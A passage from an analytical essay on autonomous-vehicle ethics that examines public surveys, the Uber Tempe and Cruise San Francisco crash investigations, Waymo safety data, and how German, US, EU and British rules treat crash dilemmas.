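Gill also found that, of the ten challenges, only the passenger dilemma predicted people's intention to buy a driverless car. The more points people gave it, the less likely they were to want one. Worry about the dilemma could have put them off, or people who already disliked driverless cars could have given more points to the most frightening item on the list.

Other research also suggests that morality affects acceptance of autonomous vehicles. Hurst and Sintov based the conclusion in the title of *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* on four studies with 3,937 people in total. But a company might earn that kind of trust in many ways, including by making cars that leave cyclists enough room.

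### What people worry about before anyone mentions a dilemma

A ranking exercise can't show what people would have thought of by themselves. *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024) comes closer to showing this, although it was a small study of how a car might explain its driving. Its 41 participants talked about why they did or didn't trust self-driving cars, and their most common concern was whether the car could drive safely and reliably. Some worried only about rare or extreme situations, others about any pedestrian, animal or driver who might do something unexpected. They also mentioned distrust of the companies, software released without enough testing, legal liability, lost jobs and losing the fun of driving.

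They wanted to know when they could rely on the car and to be able to take over if they felt uneasy. These are worries about reliability and control. The researchers don't list choosing victims among the concerns.

Larger polls also suggest that people could be afraid of driverless cars without the trolley dilemma. The Day's *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey* reports that in a May 2017 survey of 4,135 American adults, 56% were unwilling to ride in a driverless vehicle and 54% were worried about the technology. The main reasons for not wanting to ride were safety concerns and a lack of trust, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' attitudes toward driverless vehicles*. "Lack of trust" could include a fear that the car will sacrifice its passenger, so the survey doesn't rule out the dilemma as a source of fear.

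Bonnefon later found a more mundane reason for reluctance about self-driving cars. He, Rahwan and Shariff asked 3,000 Americans about their driving, and 93% thought they were at least 10% safer than the average driver. Bonnefon explains in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that such people have no reason to want a car that is only a bit safer than average. Those who thought themselves 70 to 95% better than average wanted self-driving cars to eliminate about 90% of accidents. If this is right, many people would turn down a car that could save their lives even if they had never heard of the trolley problem.

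Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars*, published in March 2022, found that 63% of Americans wouldn't want to ride in one. Pew had changed the question, so this doesn't prove that attitudes had hardened. It also found that 83% expected the cars to put drivers out of work and 76% expected them to be easy to hack in dangerous ways, but Pew had named these possibilities for them. The undated *Driverless Cars poll results* found that 40% of respondents were "not at all enthusiastic" and another 28% "not very enthusiastic".

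Pew also found that 54% of people who had heard a lot about driverless cars wanted to ride in one, compared with 32% of those who had heard a little and about one in five of those who had heard nothing. Enthusiasts presumably read more about the cars, so this doesn't prove that coverage wins people over. But if coverage as a whole were frightening people away, one would expect the opposite pattern. Pew asked these questions before Waymo's recent expansion, and people who now see empty cars driving in their own city may have different fears.

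### Pew asks whom the car should protect

The 2022 survey asked Americans whose safety the car's computer should put first if an accident was unavoidable. Of those surveyed, 40% chose the passengers, 18% chose the people outside the car, and 41% weren't sure. Pew Research Center introduces the results by retelling the trolley problem and says software developers and industry leaders "must grapple with" a modern version of it, though it adds that some experts question whether the comparison is useful.

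Among Americans who chose a side in Pew's survey, more than twice as many would save the passengers as the pedestrians, but the largest group was unsure. Pew reported no figures for treating everyone alike or saving the greater number. Judging by Bigman and Gray's results, many of the unsure would probably have chosen one of those options. Pew's question also didn't specify how many people were in danger. Most people surveyed by Bonnefon and colleagues would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, and the same person could easily give that answer and still favor passengers in Pew's question.

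Pew's respondents agreed much more about testing. In the same survey, 87% said driverless cars should have to meet a higher standard than ordinary ones, and 71% said they would find the cars more acceptable with regular reports on the accidents the cars cause.

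## What crash investigations and fleet data show going wrong

The most detailed account of how one of these cars crashed is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), about an Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona. The board is a US federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame. A report by lawyers and engineers whom Cruise hired covers a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. Most of what went wrong in the two crashes concerns things that are assumed in a trolley case, such as the car knowing what is in front of it.

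### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with a safety driver behind the wheel. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The car could have stopped in about two seconds if it had braked as hard as the road allowed.

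| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Would stay where it was |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Would stay where it was |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between the two predictions above |
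| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Would stay where it was |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Would ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around it |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The software detected an object, but whenever it changed the object's label, it stopped using the earlier movements to predict a path. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new, stationary object. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk if it had classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her as one for a while, but it never did. Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. It trained its safety drivers to expect them, and the drivers told investigators that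 they encountered them during tests.

The software detected that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision required very hard or very sudden braking. Uber added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for something that wasn't there. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to take over, but it didn't alert her that the delay had begun. Afterwards, it would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the crash, not merely to make it less severe.

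A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. When the wait began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at Uber's maximum of 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

which is 18 mph instead of 39. But brakes don't reach full force instantly, and Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Under that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber abolished the wait and quadrupled the limit, which on the same assumptions gives about 24 mph. So a setting that sounds like a detail of ride comfort could make a difference of 11 mph to a pedestrian.

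The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during tests because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which overstates the system's performance, but in track testing with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either narrowly missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

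That left the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Footage from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Uber had two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it switched to one so it could run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the footage from inside the cars, even though occasional checks had already caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The company had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety.

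The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and blamed both on the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Listing the driver first among the causes is debatable. The same report cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system for rare failures, and that they get worse as the system improves. Uber knew its software had gaps and relied on one person, alone in a car at night, to compensate for them. It should have expected this to fail eventually.

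### The Cruise car in San Francisco

The second crash began with a human driver. Cruise (2024) published the report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the timelines scattered through these documents and gave an account much more critical of the car than theirs.

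On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light while a woman was crossing ahead of them against her signal. While she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The prediction was right, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a person in a crosswalk. She then stopped in front of the Nissan, with oncoming traffic blocking her way. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it compared each path only with the Cruise car's own and didn't check whether the Nissan might hit her.

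The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. She entered the lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, and the car could have avoided her completely by braking at once. It sent the command about half a second later, because something was occupying the space ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph. (Exponent thought an attentive human could not have reacted in time either, according to Koopman, who objects that Cruise's case for the technology rested on its reacting faster than humans.)

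The Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian and stopped with her underneath. Its software had recorded a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after some kinds of collision, to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", and it moved off again one twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because the software detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have gone on for 100 feet. One of its cameras had her legs in view throughout. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes the manoeuvre to software errors in identifying the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own location. She survived with severe injuries.

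Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. He suspects that Cruise made its cars so quick to clear the road because the company had faced intense criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise tried to show regulators the full video that day but didn't mention the dragging, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that had left out the Nissan. Cruise gave journalists a shorter clip that didn't show the dragging.

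Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. That conclusion now looks generous, because Cruise has since accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and to comply with conditions for three years. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reporting (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to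 Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*).

### Specification, reliability or control

Most of these failures fit one of the three categories reasonably well, but several could go in another.

| What went wrong | Best fit | Why it is arguable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber's software kept relabelling Herzberg | Reliability | Hardly arguable |
| It discarded her track with every new label | Specification | Engineers chose this rule, but its effect was unreliable prediction |
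| It made no allowance for crossing away from a crosswalk | Specification | Uber did want the car to avoid pedestrians, and it failed to |
| It waited a second and then didn't brake hard | Specification | Uber was relying on the safety driver, so control failed too |
| Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Reliability | The system was also a means of correcting Uber's software |
| The safety driver watched her phone and supervisors didn't check | Control | Hardly arguable |
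| Cruise's car sped up toward a woman in its lane | Specification | Its prediction about her was correct |
| It lost track of her and recorded a side impact | Reliability | Hardly arguable |
| It pulled over immediately | Specification | A correct diagnosis of the collision might have prevented it |
| Remote staff connected too late | Control | The car would have had to wait for them, which is specification |
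| Cruise left the dragging out of its reports | Control | The company failed here, not the car |

The pull-over is the hardest failure to classify. It could be seen as a failure of reliability, in which the car applied a sensible rule to the wrong situation. The rule also made no allowance for a misread collision, though any car will sometimes misread one. If Cruise had programmed its cars to stay stopped until they had located everyone, the same misreading would have done no further harm.

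I have placed Cruise's reports under "control" because regulators can't supervise or stop a system if they don't know what it did. Safety culture helps to explain several rows, so it doesn't belong in any one of them.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car, and Uber's system reported none in Tempe. The brakes worked in both crashes, unlike in the Moral Machine, but the software applied them too late or hardly at all.

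### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

Gary Marcus's 2012 dilemma put a school bus full of children in the path of a driverless car. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had a more ordinary problem with school buses. Its cars drove past buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the cars sometimes slowed down or stopped first, then continued past the bus.

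Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 cars (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo reported no collisions in the filing (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*).

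On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 of the cars because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the update. It will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that this is not a finding against Waymo and that the total number of incidents is hidden. Without the total, "most" is hard to interpret. Almost a year passed between the update and the inquiry, so incidents could have accumulated even if they had become rarer. Still, a fix that worked properly should have left few incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, which could mean either that the cars now stop for school buses or that their violations have gone undetected.

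It isn't clear from these accounts whether the cars misread the stop arm or followed a bad rule about when to move off again, so the fault could be in reliability or specification. The recall is an example of control. Waymo could change the software in thousands of cars at once, and a regulator could check the result, but neither guarantees that the change solves the problem.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at that time of day. Waymo's comparison doesn't answer this,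 because it only concerns how fast a driver would have reacted, and a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph past double-parked cars.

### What the fleets' records add

An investigation explains one crash but can't show how common such crashes are. Early fleet records didn't help much either. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. Someone looking only at these records might have concluded that other drivers were the main danger.

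Cruise's record was similarly misleading. The company said the San Francisco crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. With so few injuries, its cars had also almost never had to respond after hitting a person.

Waymo has driven far enough for more useful comparisons. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, published one in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, through January 2025, and compares Waymo's crashes with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. Waymo's figures through September 2025, which cover 127 million miles, show 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries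 or deaths and 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

These differences are large, and the obvious objections probably don't explain them. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report its own, so the researchers had to adjust the human figures. Mistakes in that adjustment matter less for serious injuries, which people usually report. A bigger limitation is that Waymo employees did the analysis, although they used crash reports that anyone can download. The results also apply only to Waymo, in the places and conditions where it operates.

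The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so an average fleet would have about 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles. Such a fleet would still have roughly a one in five chance of having no deaths over that distance.

Injury rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. The 25 violations that schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded would not have changed Waymo's figures, since there were no collisions. A car could regularly pass stopped school buses and still look safe in these statistics until it hit a child.

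### Whether anybody had to choose a victim

In both the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, the car could have taken a safer action without hitting somebody else. Uber's car had planned to steer around Herzberg, but the plan failed because the software mispredicted her path. The Cruise car needed to brake sooner and then stay still. The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash and Koopman's reconstruction of the San Francisco one don't describe a choice between victims, and the accounts of Waymo's school-bus violations and the Santa Monica collision don't mention one either.

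Of the 37 incidents on Uber's list, one comes closest to a dilemma. An oncoming vehicle had entered the test car's lane, and the safety driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car. That was a choice between two collisions, but a human made it, and it was easy. It would have been a trolley case only if someone had been in the parked car or standing next to it.

These few incidents can't rule out that a driverless car has faced a trolley case. A proper search would start with the thousands of crash descriptions that companies have filed with NHTSA, but even those might not reveal one. If a car's planner compared two paths that both led to a collision, its logs would show only that one path had scored better. An investigator would have to ask which paths the car had rejected and who was in them. The NTSB had no reason to ask that about Tempe, because the car had failed at the much simpler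 task of identifying a pedestrian and predicting her path.

### Risk that investigators don't see

Driverless cars could still be dividing risk unfairly even if a thorough search found no trolley cases. Investigators look for the causes of individual crashes, and no single crash would reveal the small differences in risk behind the statistical trolley problem.

Both investigations describe decisions about who should bear a risk, although nobody presents them that way. Uber's one-second wait reduced needless sudden braking, which mainly endangers people inside the car and those driving behind it. This was a real concern, because other vehicles had already rear-ended its test cars 25 times in about 18 months. But the wait increased the danger to anyone in front of the car. Cruise's quick pull-over spared other motorists a delay but endangered anyone lying injured near the car. The engineers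 may never have thought of these settings as choices between groups of people.

A fall in total injuries can also hide a rise among one group. In an invented example, human drivers in a city injure 100 pedestrians a year, five of them in wheelchairs. Driverless cars replace those drivers and injure only 20 pedestrians a year, but eight are in wheelchairs, because the software is bad at recognising wheelchairs. Pedestrian injuries have fallen by 80%, while injuries to wheelchair users have risen by 60%. Investigators might correctly trace each of the eight crashes to a recognition error without noticing that wheelchair users are being injured more often than before.

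In Waymo's published comparison, pedestrians and cyclists as groups appear to be much safer around its cars than around human drivers. The comparison doesn't divide pedestrians by age or disability, or compare neighbourhoods. A crash count also doesn't show how closely the cars pass cyclists, or how fast they drive past parked vans when nobody steps out. Waymo's cars record their own speed and the position of everything they detect, so the company could calculate and publish these passing distances and speeds.

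## What laws and official guidance say about crash dilemmas

Lin hoped in 2013 that lawmakers would think about the ethics of driverless cars before a public backlash forced them to, and some did. Germany appointed an ethics commission in 2016 and later put part of its advice into law. The United States added an item on ethics to its national policy and dropped it a year later. Official texts show how much space crash dilemmas took up and what the rules require of a car, though not what officials discussed in private.

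### Germany's 20 rules

Germany's transport minister asked 14 people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. The group, chaired by former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. It first met on 30 September 2016, a week before Car and Driver published the Mercedes-Benz interview. Its report for the ministry (BMVI), *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, came out in June 2017 and contains 20 rules.

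| Subject | Rules | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a car should do when harm is unavoidable | 7, 8, 9 | 3 |
| Safety, licensing and accident prevention | 1, 2, 3, 5, 18 | 5 |
| Freedom to use automation or refuse it | 4, 6 | 2 |
| Responsibility and liability | 10, 11 | 2 |
| Surveillance, hacking and data | 13, 14, 15 | 3 |
| Handing over control and stopping safely | 16, 17, 19 | 3 |
| Public information and driver education | 12, 20 | 2 |

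Rule 5 could also go in the first row because it mentions dilemmas, but it mainly requires cars to drive defensively enough to prevent dilemmas.

The three rules on unavoidable harm contain about a fifth of the words in the English version of the rules, mostly because rule 8 is long. One of the commission's five working groups dealt with unavoidable harm, and about four of the report's 17 pages of discussion cover it. The report lists only one of the nine outside experts who addressed the commission as speaking about dilemmas. By each of these measures, the subject made up between a tenth and a quarter of the commission's work.

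That is a lot of attention for something so rare. Dilemmas are also most likely to crowd out other issues when a committee has only ten months to work. But the commission still covered most of what went wrong in Tempe and San Francisco. It said that it should always be clear who is in control, that cars should be able to reach a safe condition without human help, and that manufacturers should keep improving cars they have already sold.

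### What the commission decided about dilemmas

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission knew this could go wrong, since damaging a road tanker might cause an oil spill and another collision might cut off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because cars could feasibly follow it and it would give the best result in most cases.

Rule 8 covers choices between one human life and another. The commission thought nobody could standardise or program these choices in a way beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court judges culpability afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, whereas a programmer would have to decide in advance and for everyone.

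The commission illustrated this with children playing on a hillside road. A human driver could choose to drive off a cliff or risk killing the children. If software makes the choice, the commission argued, the driver no longer makes a decision about their own life. The children have no say either way, but the worry is reasonable for a car with a steering wheel. It doesn't apply to a robotaxi, whose passenger could never make that decision.

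For the trolley problem, the commission cited a 1951 article by the German jurist Hans Welzel, published 16 years before Foot's tram example. Rule 8, the commission's longest rule on dilemmas, ends by recommending an independent public agency, much like the NTSB, to learn from accidents involving automated vehicles.

Rule 9 bars a car from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". It is hard to see at first how a company could program a car to reduce the number of injuries without offsetting victims.

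The commission's answer depends on whether the victims can be identified when the decision is made. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006 that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, but that case concerned shooting down hijacked planes, where the victims would be known. When a company writes driving software, nobody knows who will be hit, so a program that lowers everyone's risk is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it eventually kills. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

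Suppose that each road user would have a 30 in a million chance of dying in a year if cars always stayed in their lane, and a 20 in a million chance if cars were programmed to minimise injuries. The commission could accept the injury-minimising program, because everybody gains equally. But suppose the program cut the risk to 12 in a million for people in cars and only to 28 in a million for cyclists. Everybody would still be safer, but the commission's reasoning would no longer clearly cover the program, because the commission asked for the risk to fall "in equal measure". Few real programs would meet that condition, since even moving a car 20 cm within its lane makes one group safer and another less safe. Rule 9 is therefore little help with the statistical trolley problem.

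The commission also failed to agree on the question closest to the original tram problem, which is what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the car can only affect how many die. Choosing the fewest deaths seemed reasonable to the commission, but it wrote that it "has not yet been able to bring its discussions to a satisfactory end" and recommended further study.

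### What the 2021 law kept

Germany's law on autonomous driving took effect in July 2021. It allows driverless cars in approved areas if a person called the technical supervisor can remotely switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre. Part of the second of the law's ten technical requirements deals with dilemmas. The car must have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce harm and that puts human life above everything else. If lives are at risk whatever the car does, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

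Most of the other requirements concern supervision and failure. For example, the car has to recognise its own limits, put itself in a safe state, alert the supervisor and keep a radio connection.

Parliament therefore kept rule 7 and the first sentence of rule 9. It left out the commission's ban on sacrificing people who had no part in creating the danger, and it didn't settle whether a car may aim for the smaller group. A company can comply with the parts Parliament kept without ranking anybody, so the rule is far easier to follow than one would expect from the debate about dilemmas.

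The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, commented on the bill in March 2021. Its first request was to add a provision on police officers' signals and directions to the paragraph containing the dilemma rules, according to *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), published by Germany's parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag. An expert statement on the bill, also published by the Bundestag, discussed ethics alongside cybersecurity and data protection. The ordinance that puts the law into practice, published by the justice ministry, the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, includes a requirement that the motor vehicle authority check each applicant's plans for IT security and data protection.

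### An American item on ethics

The American regulator NHTSA had published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* slightly earlier, in September 2016. The policy asked companies to assess their cars in 15 areas. The eleventh, "Ethical Considerations", takes up about 1% of the text.

NHTSA's first example was a double-parked vehicle blocking the lane, not a trolley case. The car can get past only by crossing a double yellow line, so mobility conflicts with safety and the law. Lin's tree branch example is nearly the same. Only three sentences of the guidance deal with protecting one person when that would harm another. In them, NHTSA didn't tell companies whom to protect, but it wanted companies to develop their solutions openly, with advice from regulators and road users.

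The US Department of Transportation's fact sheet *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety* summarised the ethics item as how vehicles are programmed to address "conflict dilemmas on the road". Anyone who read only the fact sheet would have expected trolley cases. This is a small example of officials narrowing a broader ethical question to its most dramatic part.

The broader part of NHTSA's guidance was more useful. The agency warned that software can contain an "implicit or inherent decision rule" with serious ethical consequences even if nobody intended it to, and it wanted companies to make such decisions consciously. Uber's one-second wait before braking seems to have been a rule of this kind.

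In September 2017, six months before the Tempe crash, NHTSA replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which lists 12 "safety elements", including detecting objects, falling back to a safe state, and behaviour after a crash. Ethics isn't on the list, but an endnote calls it important for companies to consider and refers them to a website.

There is no good evidence that keeping the item would have changed what Uber did. The policy was voluntary, and the 2017 guidance still recommended a hazard analysis, which should have raised the same problem.

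### Why the item disappeared

NHTSA appears to have dropped dilemmas as part of a broader cut to its guidance, so the change doesn't clearly support critics who consider the trolley framing a distraction. The agency removed privacy and vehicle registration at the same time, according to a federal paperwork notice on OMB.report, and WardsAuto reported that the new guidance was less than a third as long as the old policy.

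In *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute attributes the removal to a lack of consensus on the right ethical framework. This explanation comes from an outside group that had lobbied against the item. In comments to NHTSA, the group and the R Street Institute recalled arguing in 2016 that the agency had assumed developers could deal with such questions meaningfully, without showing that they could or that doing so would help.

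The trolley framing may have made the item easier to delete. If officials and lobbyists thought the item was about choosing victims, they might have discarded its advice about unintended decisions too. The fact sheet is consistent with this explanation, but also with the simpler one that a new administration wanted a shorter document.

### What American officials are working on now

NHTSA was still using the 12 elements in 2025, according to one of its official filings. Its plans for new rules respond to recent failures by automated cars. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and test for them. Waymo's cars had driven through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses. Driverless cars had also got in the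 way of emergency services, a problem similar to the one the Bundesrat raised about police directions in 2021.

Morrison hopes to finish these rules before President Trump's term ends. In the meantime, NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive. The US Department of Transportation likewise promised the first safety standards for how competently the cars drive in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published on 3 September 2026. The strategy's other objectives are clearer regulation, wider commercial use and easier travel between states.

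Congress is also considering a bill to ban internet-connected Chinese vehicles, but the bill concerns where cars come from and does not address crash dilemmas. Members of both parties and both chambers announced on 3 December that they had agreed on it (Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026)). It was due for a vote in the second week of December, according to Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026).

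### The European Union and Britain

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of driverless cars. Only one deals directly with dilemmas, although the group's chair, Bonnefon, had helped to create the Moral Machine. That recommendation treats dilemmas as part of distributing risk, so what a car does in an unavoidable crash can be acceptable if it follows from a fair way of sharing risk in ordinary driving. Other recommendations cover road testing, traffic rules, privacy and responsibility.

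This goes further than the German commission did, because it also covers cars that pass too close to cyclists. It is harder to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the code uses age, but would need a lot of driving data and an agreed idea of fairness to tell whether a car shares risk properly.

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles includes two rules about unavoidable danger. As in Germany, a car may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It also may not treat the lives of people outside it as less important than those of people inside. Always saving the occupants, a policy newspapers attributed to Mercedes-Benz in 2016, would break the second rule.

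Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no rule about whom a car should hit. The government must write a statement of safety principles, which has to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false information, and Cruise's reports show why this is needed. It provides for inspectors to investigate incidents, which resembles what the German commission asked for at the end of rule 8.

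The British standard is more demanding than the German one. Germany's commission required automated driving to do less harm than human driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A car could meet that requirement and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The British standard compares the car only with "careful and competent" drivers, although somebody still has to work out how often such drivers crash.

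United Nations Regulation 157, an international standard for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another one. The regulation gives no rule for choosing between victims when that is impossible.

| Text | Space given to dilemmas | Main other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German commission, 2017 | 3 of 20 rules, about a fifth of the words | Safety, data, handover, liability |
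| German law, 2021 | Part of 1 of 10 technical requirements | Supervision, safe stopping |
| US policy, 2016 | Part of 1 of 15 items | System safety, cybersecurity, testing |
| US guidance, 2017 | None of 12 elements | Detection, fallback, crash behaviour |
| EU expert group, 2020 | 1 of 20 recommendations | Testing, privacy, responsibility |
| British Act, 2024 | None | Authorisation, liability, investigation |

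### Looking for signs of distraction

Crash dilemmas reached officials. Smith said that regulators kept asking him whom a car should kill, Obama discussed the dilemmas in Wired, and a German minister's commission assigned a working group to them. The claim that the dilemmas distracted officials is stronger, because it is true only if officials neglected something else or acted later than they otherwise would have.

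California came closest to a harmful rule. Ten days after NHTSA published its 2016 policy, the state's motor vehicle department released draft rules that would have required companies to certify that their tests followed the federal guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute and R Street Institute pointed out that this would have made a voluntary document a condition for a permit. A company might then have had to show how it had addressed the ethics item before it could test a car.

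This supports what seemed the most speculative part of Templeton's argument, that voluntary government advice doesn't stay voluntary. In *Yikes* he mentions that some states were already talking about making the guidance more mandatory. But the draft would have made the other 14 items mandatory too, and NHTSA's 2017 guidance strongly encouraged states not to write it into law. I can find no permit that was refused or delayed because of a crash dilemma.

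Germany is a better test of whether crash dilemmas delayed legislation, since no other government in this comparison spent as large a share of its effort on them. Its parliament's research service describes the country as a pioneer in legislating for automated driving (Deutscher Bundestag), which suggests that the dilemmas did not hold up its legislation. Germany might have moved even faster without the commission, but the cabinet adopted a plan to carry out the results soon after the report appeared, according to Traffic Technology Today.

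People who dealt with American regulators also did not always put dilemmas first. In its comments on the 2016 policy, Consumer Reports (2016) listed better reporting of safety data first among its urgent requests. At a US Senate hearing, a senator mentioned ethics once, in a list with cybersecurity and how the car communicates with people. The German digital industry group Bitkom asked for changes to the law in February 2026, and the summary of its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) concentrates on approvals, duplicate testing and new uses for the cars.

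Regulators have also let technology onto the road without solving its dilemmas first. Smith noted in Robohub that automatic emergency braking and steering could conceivably face the same choices as a driverless car, yet some were already on sale and saving lives. The German commission made a similar comparison with airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills somebody, that is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it took every precaution one could reasonably expect.

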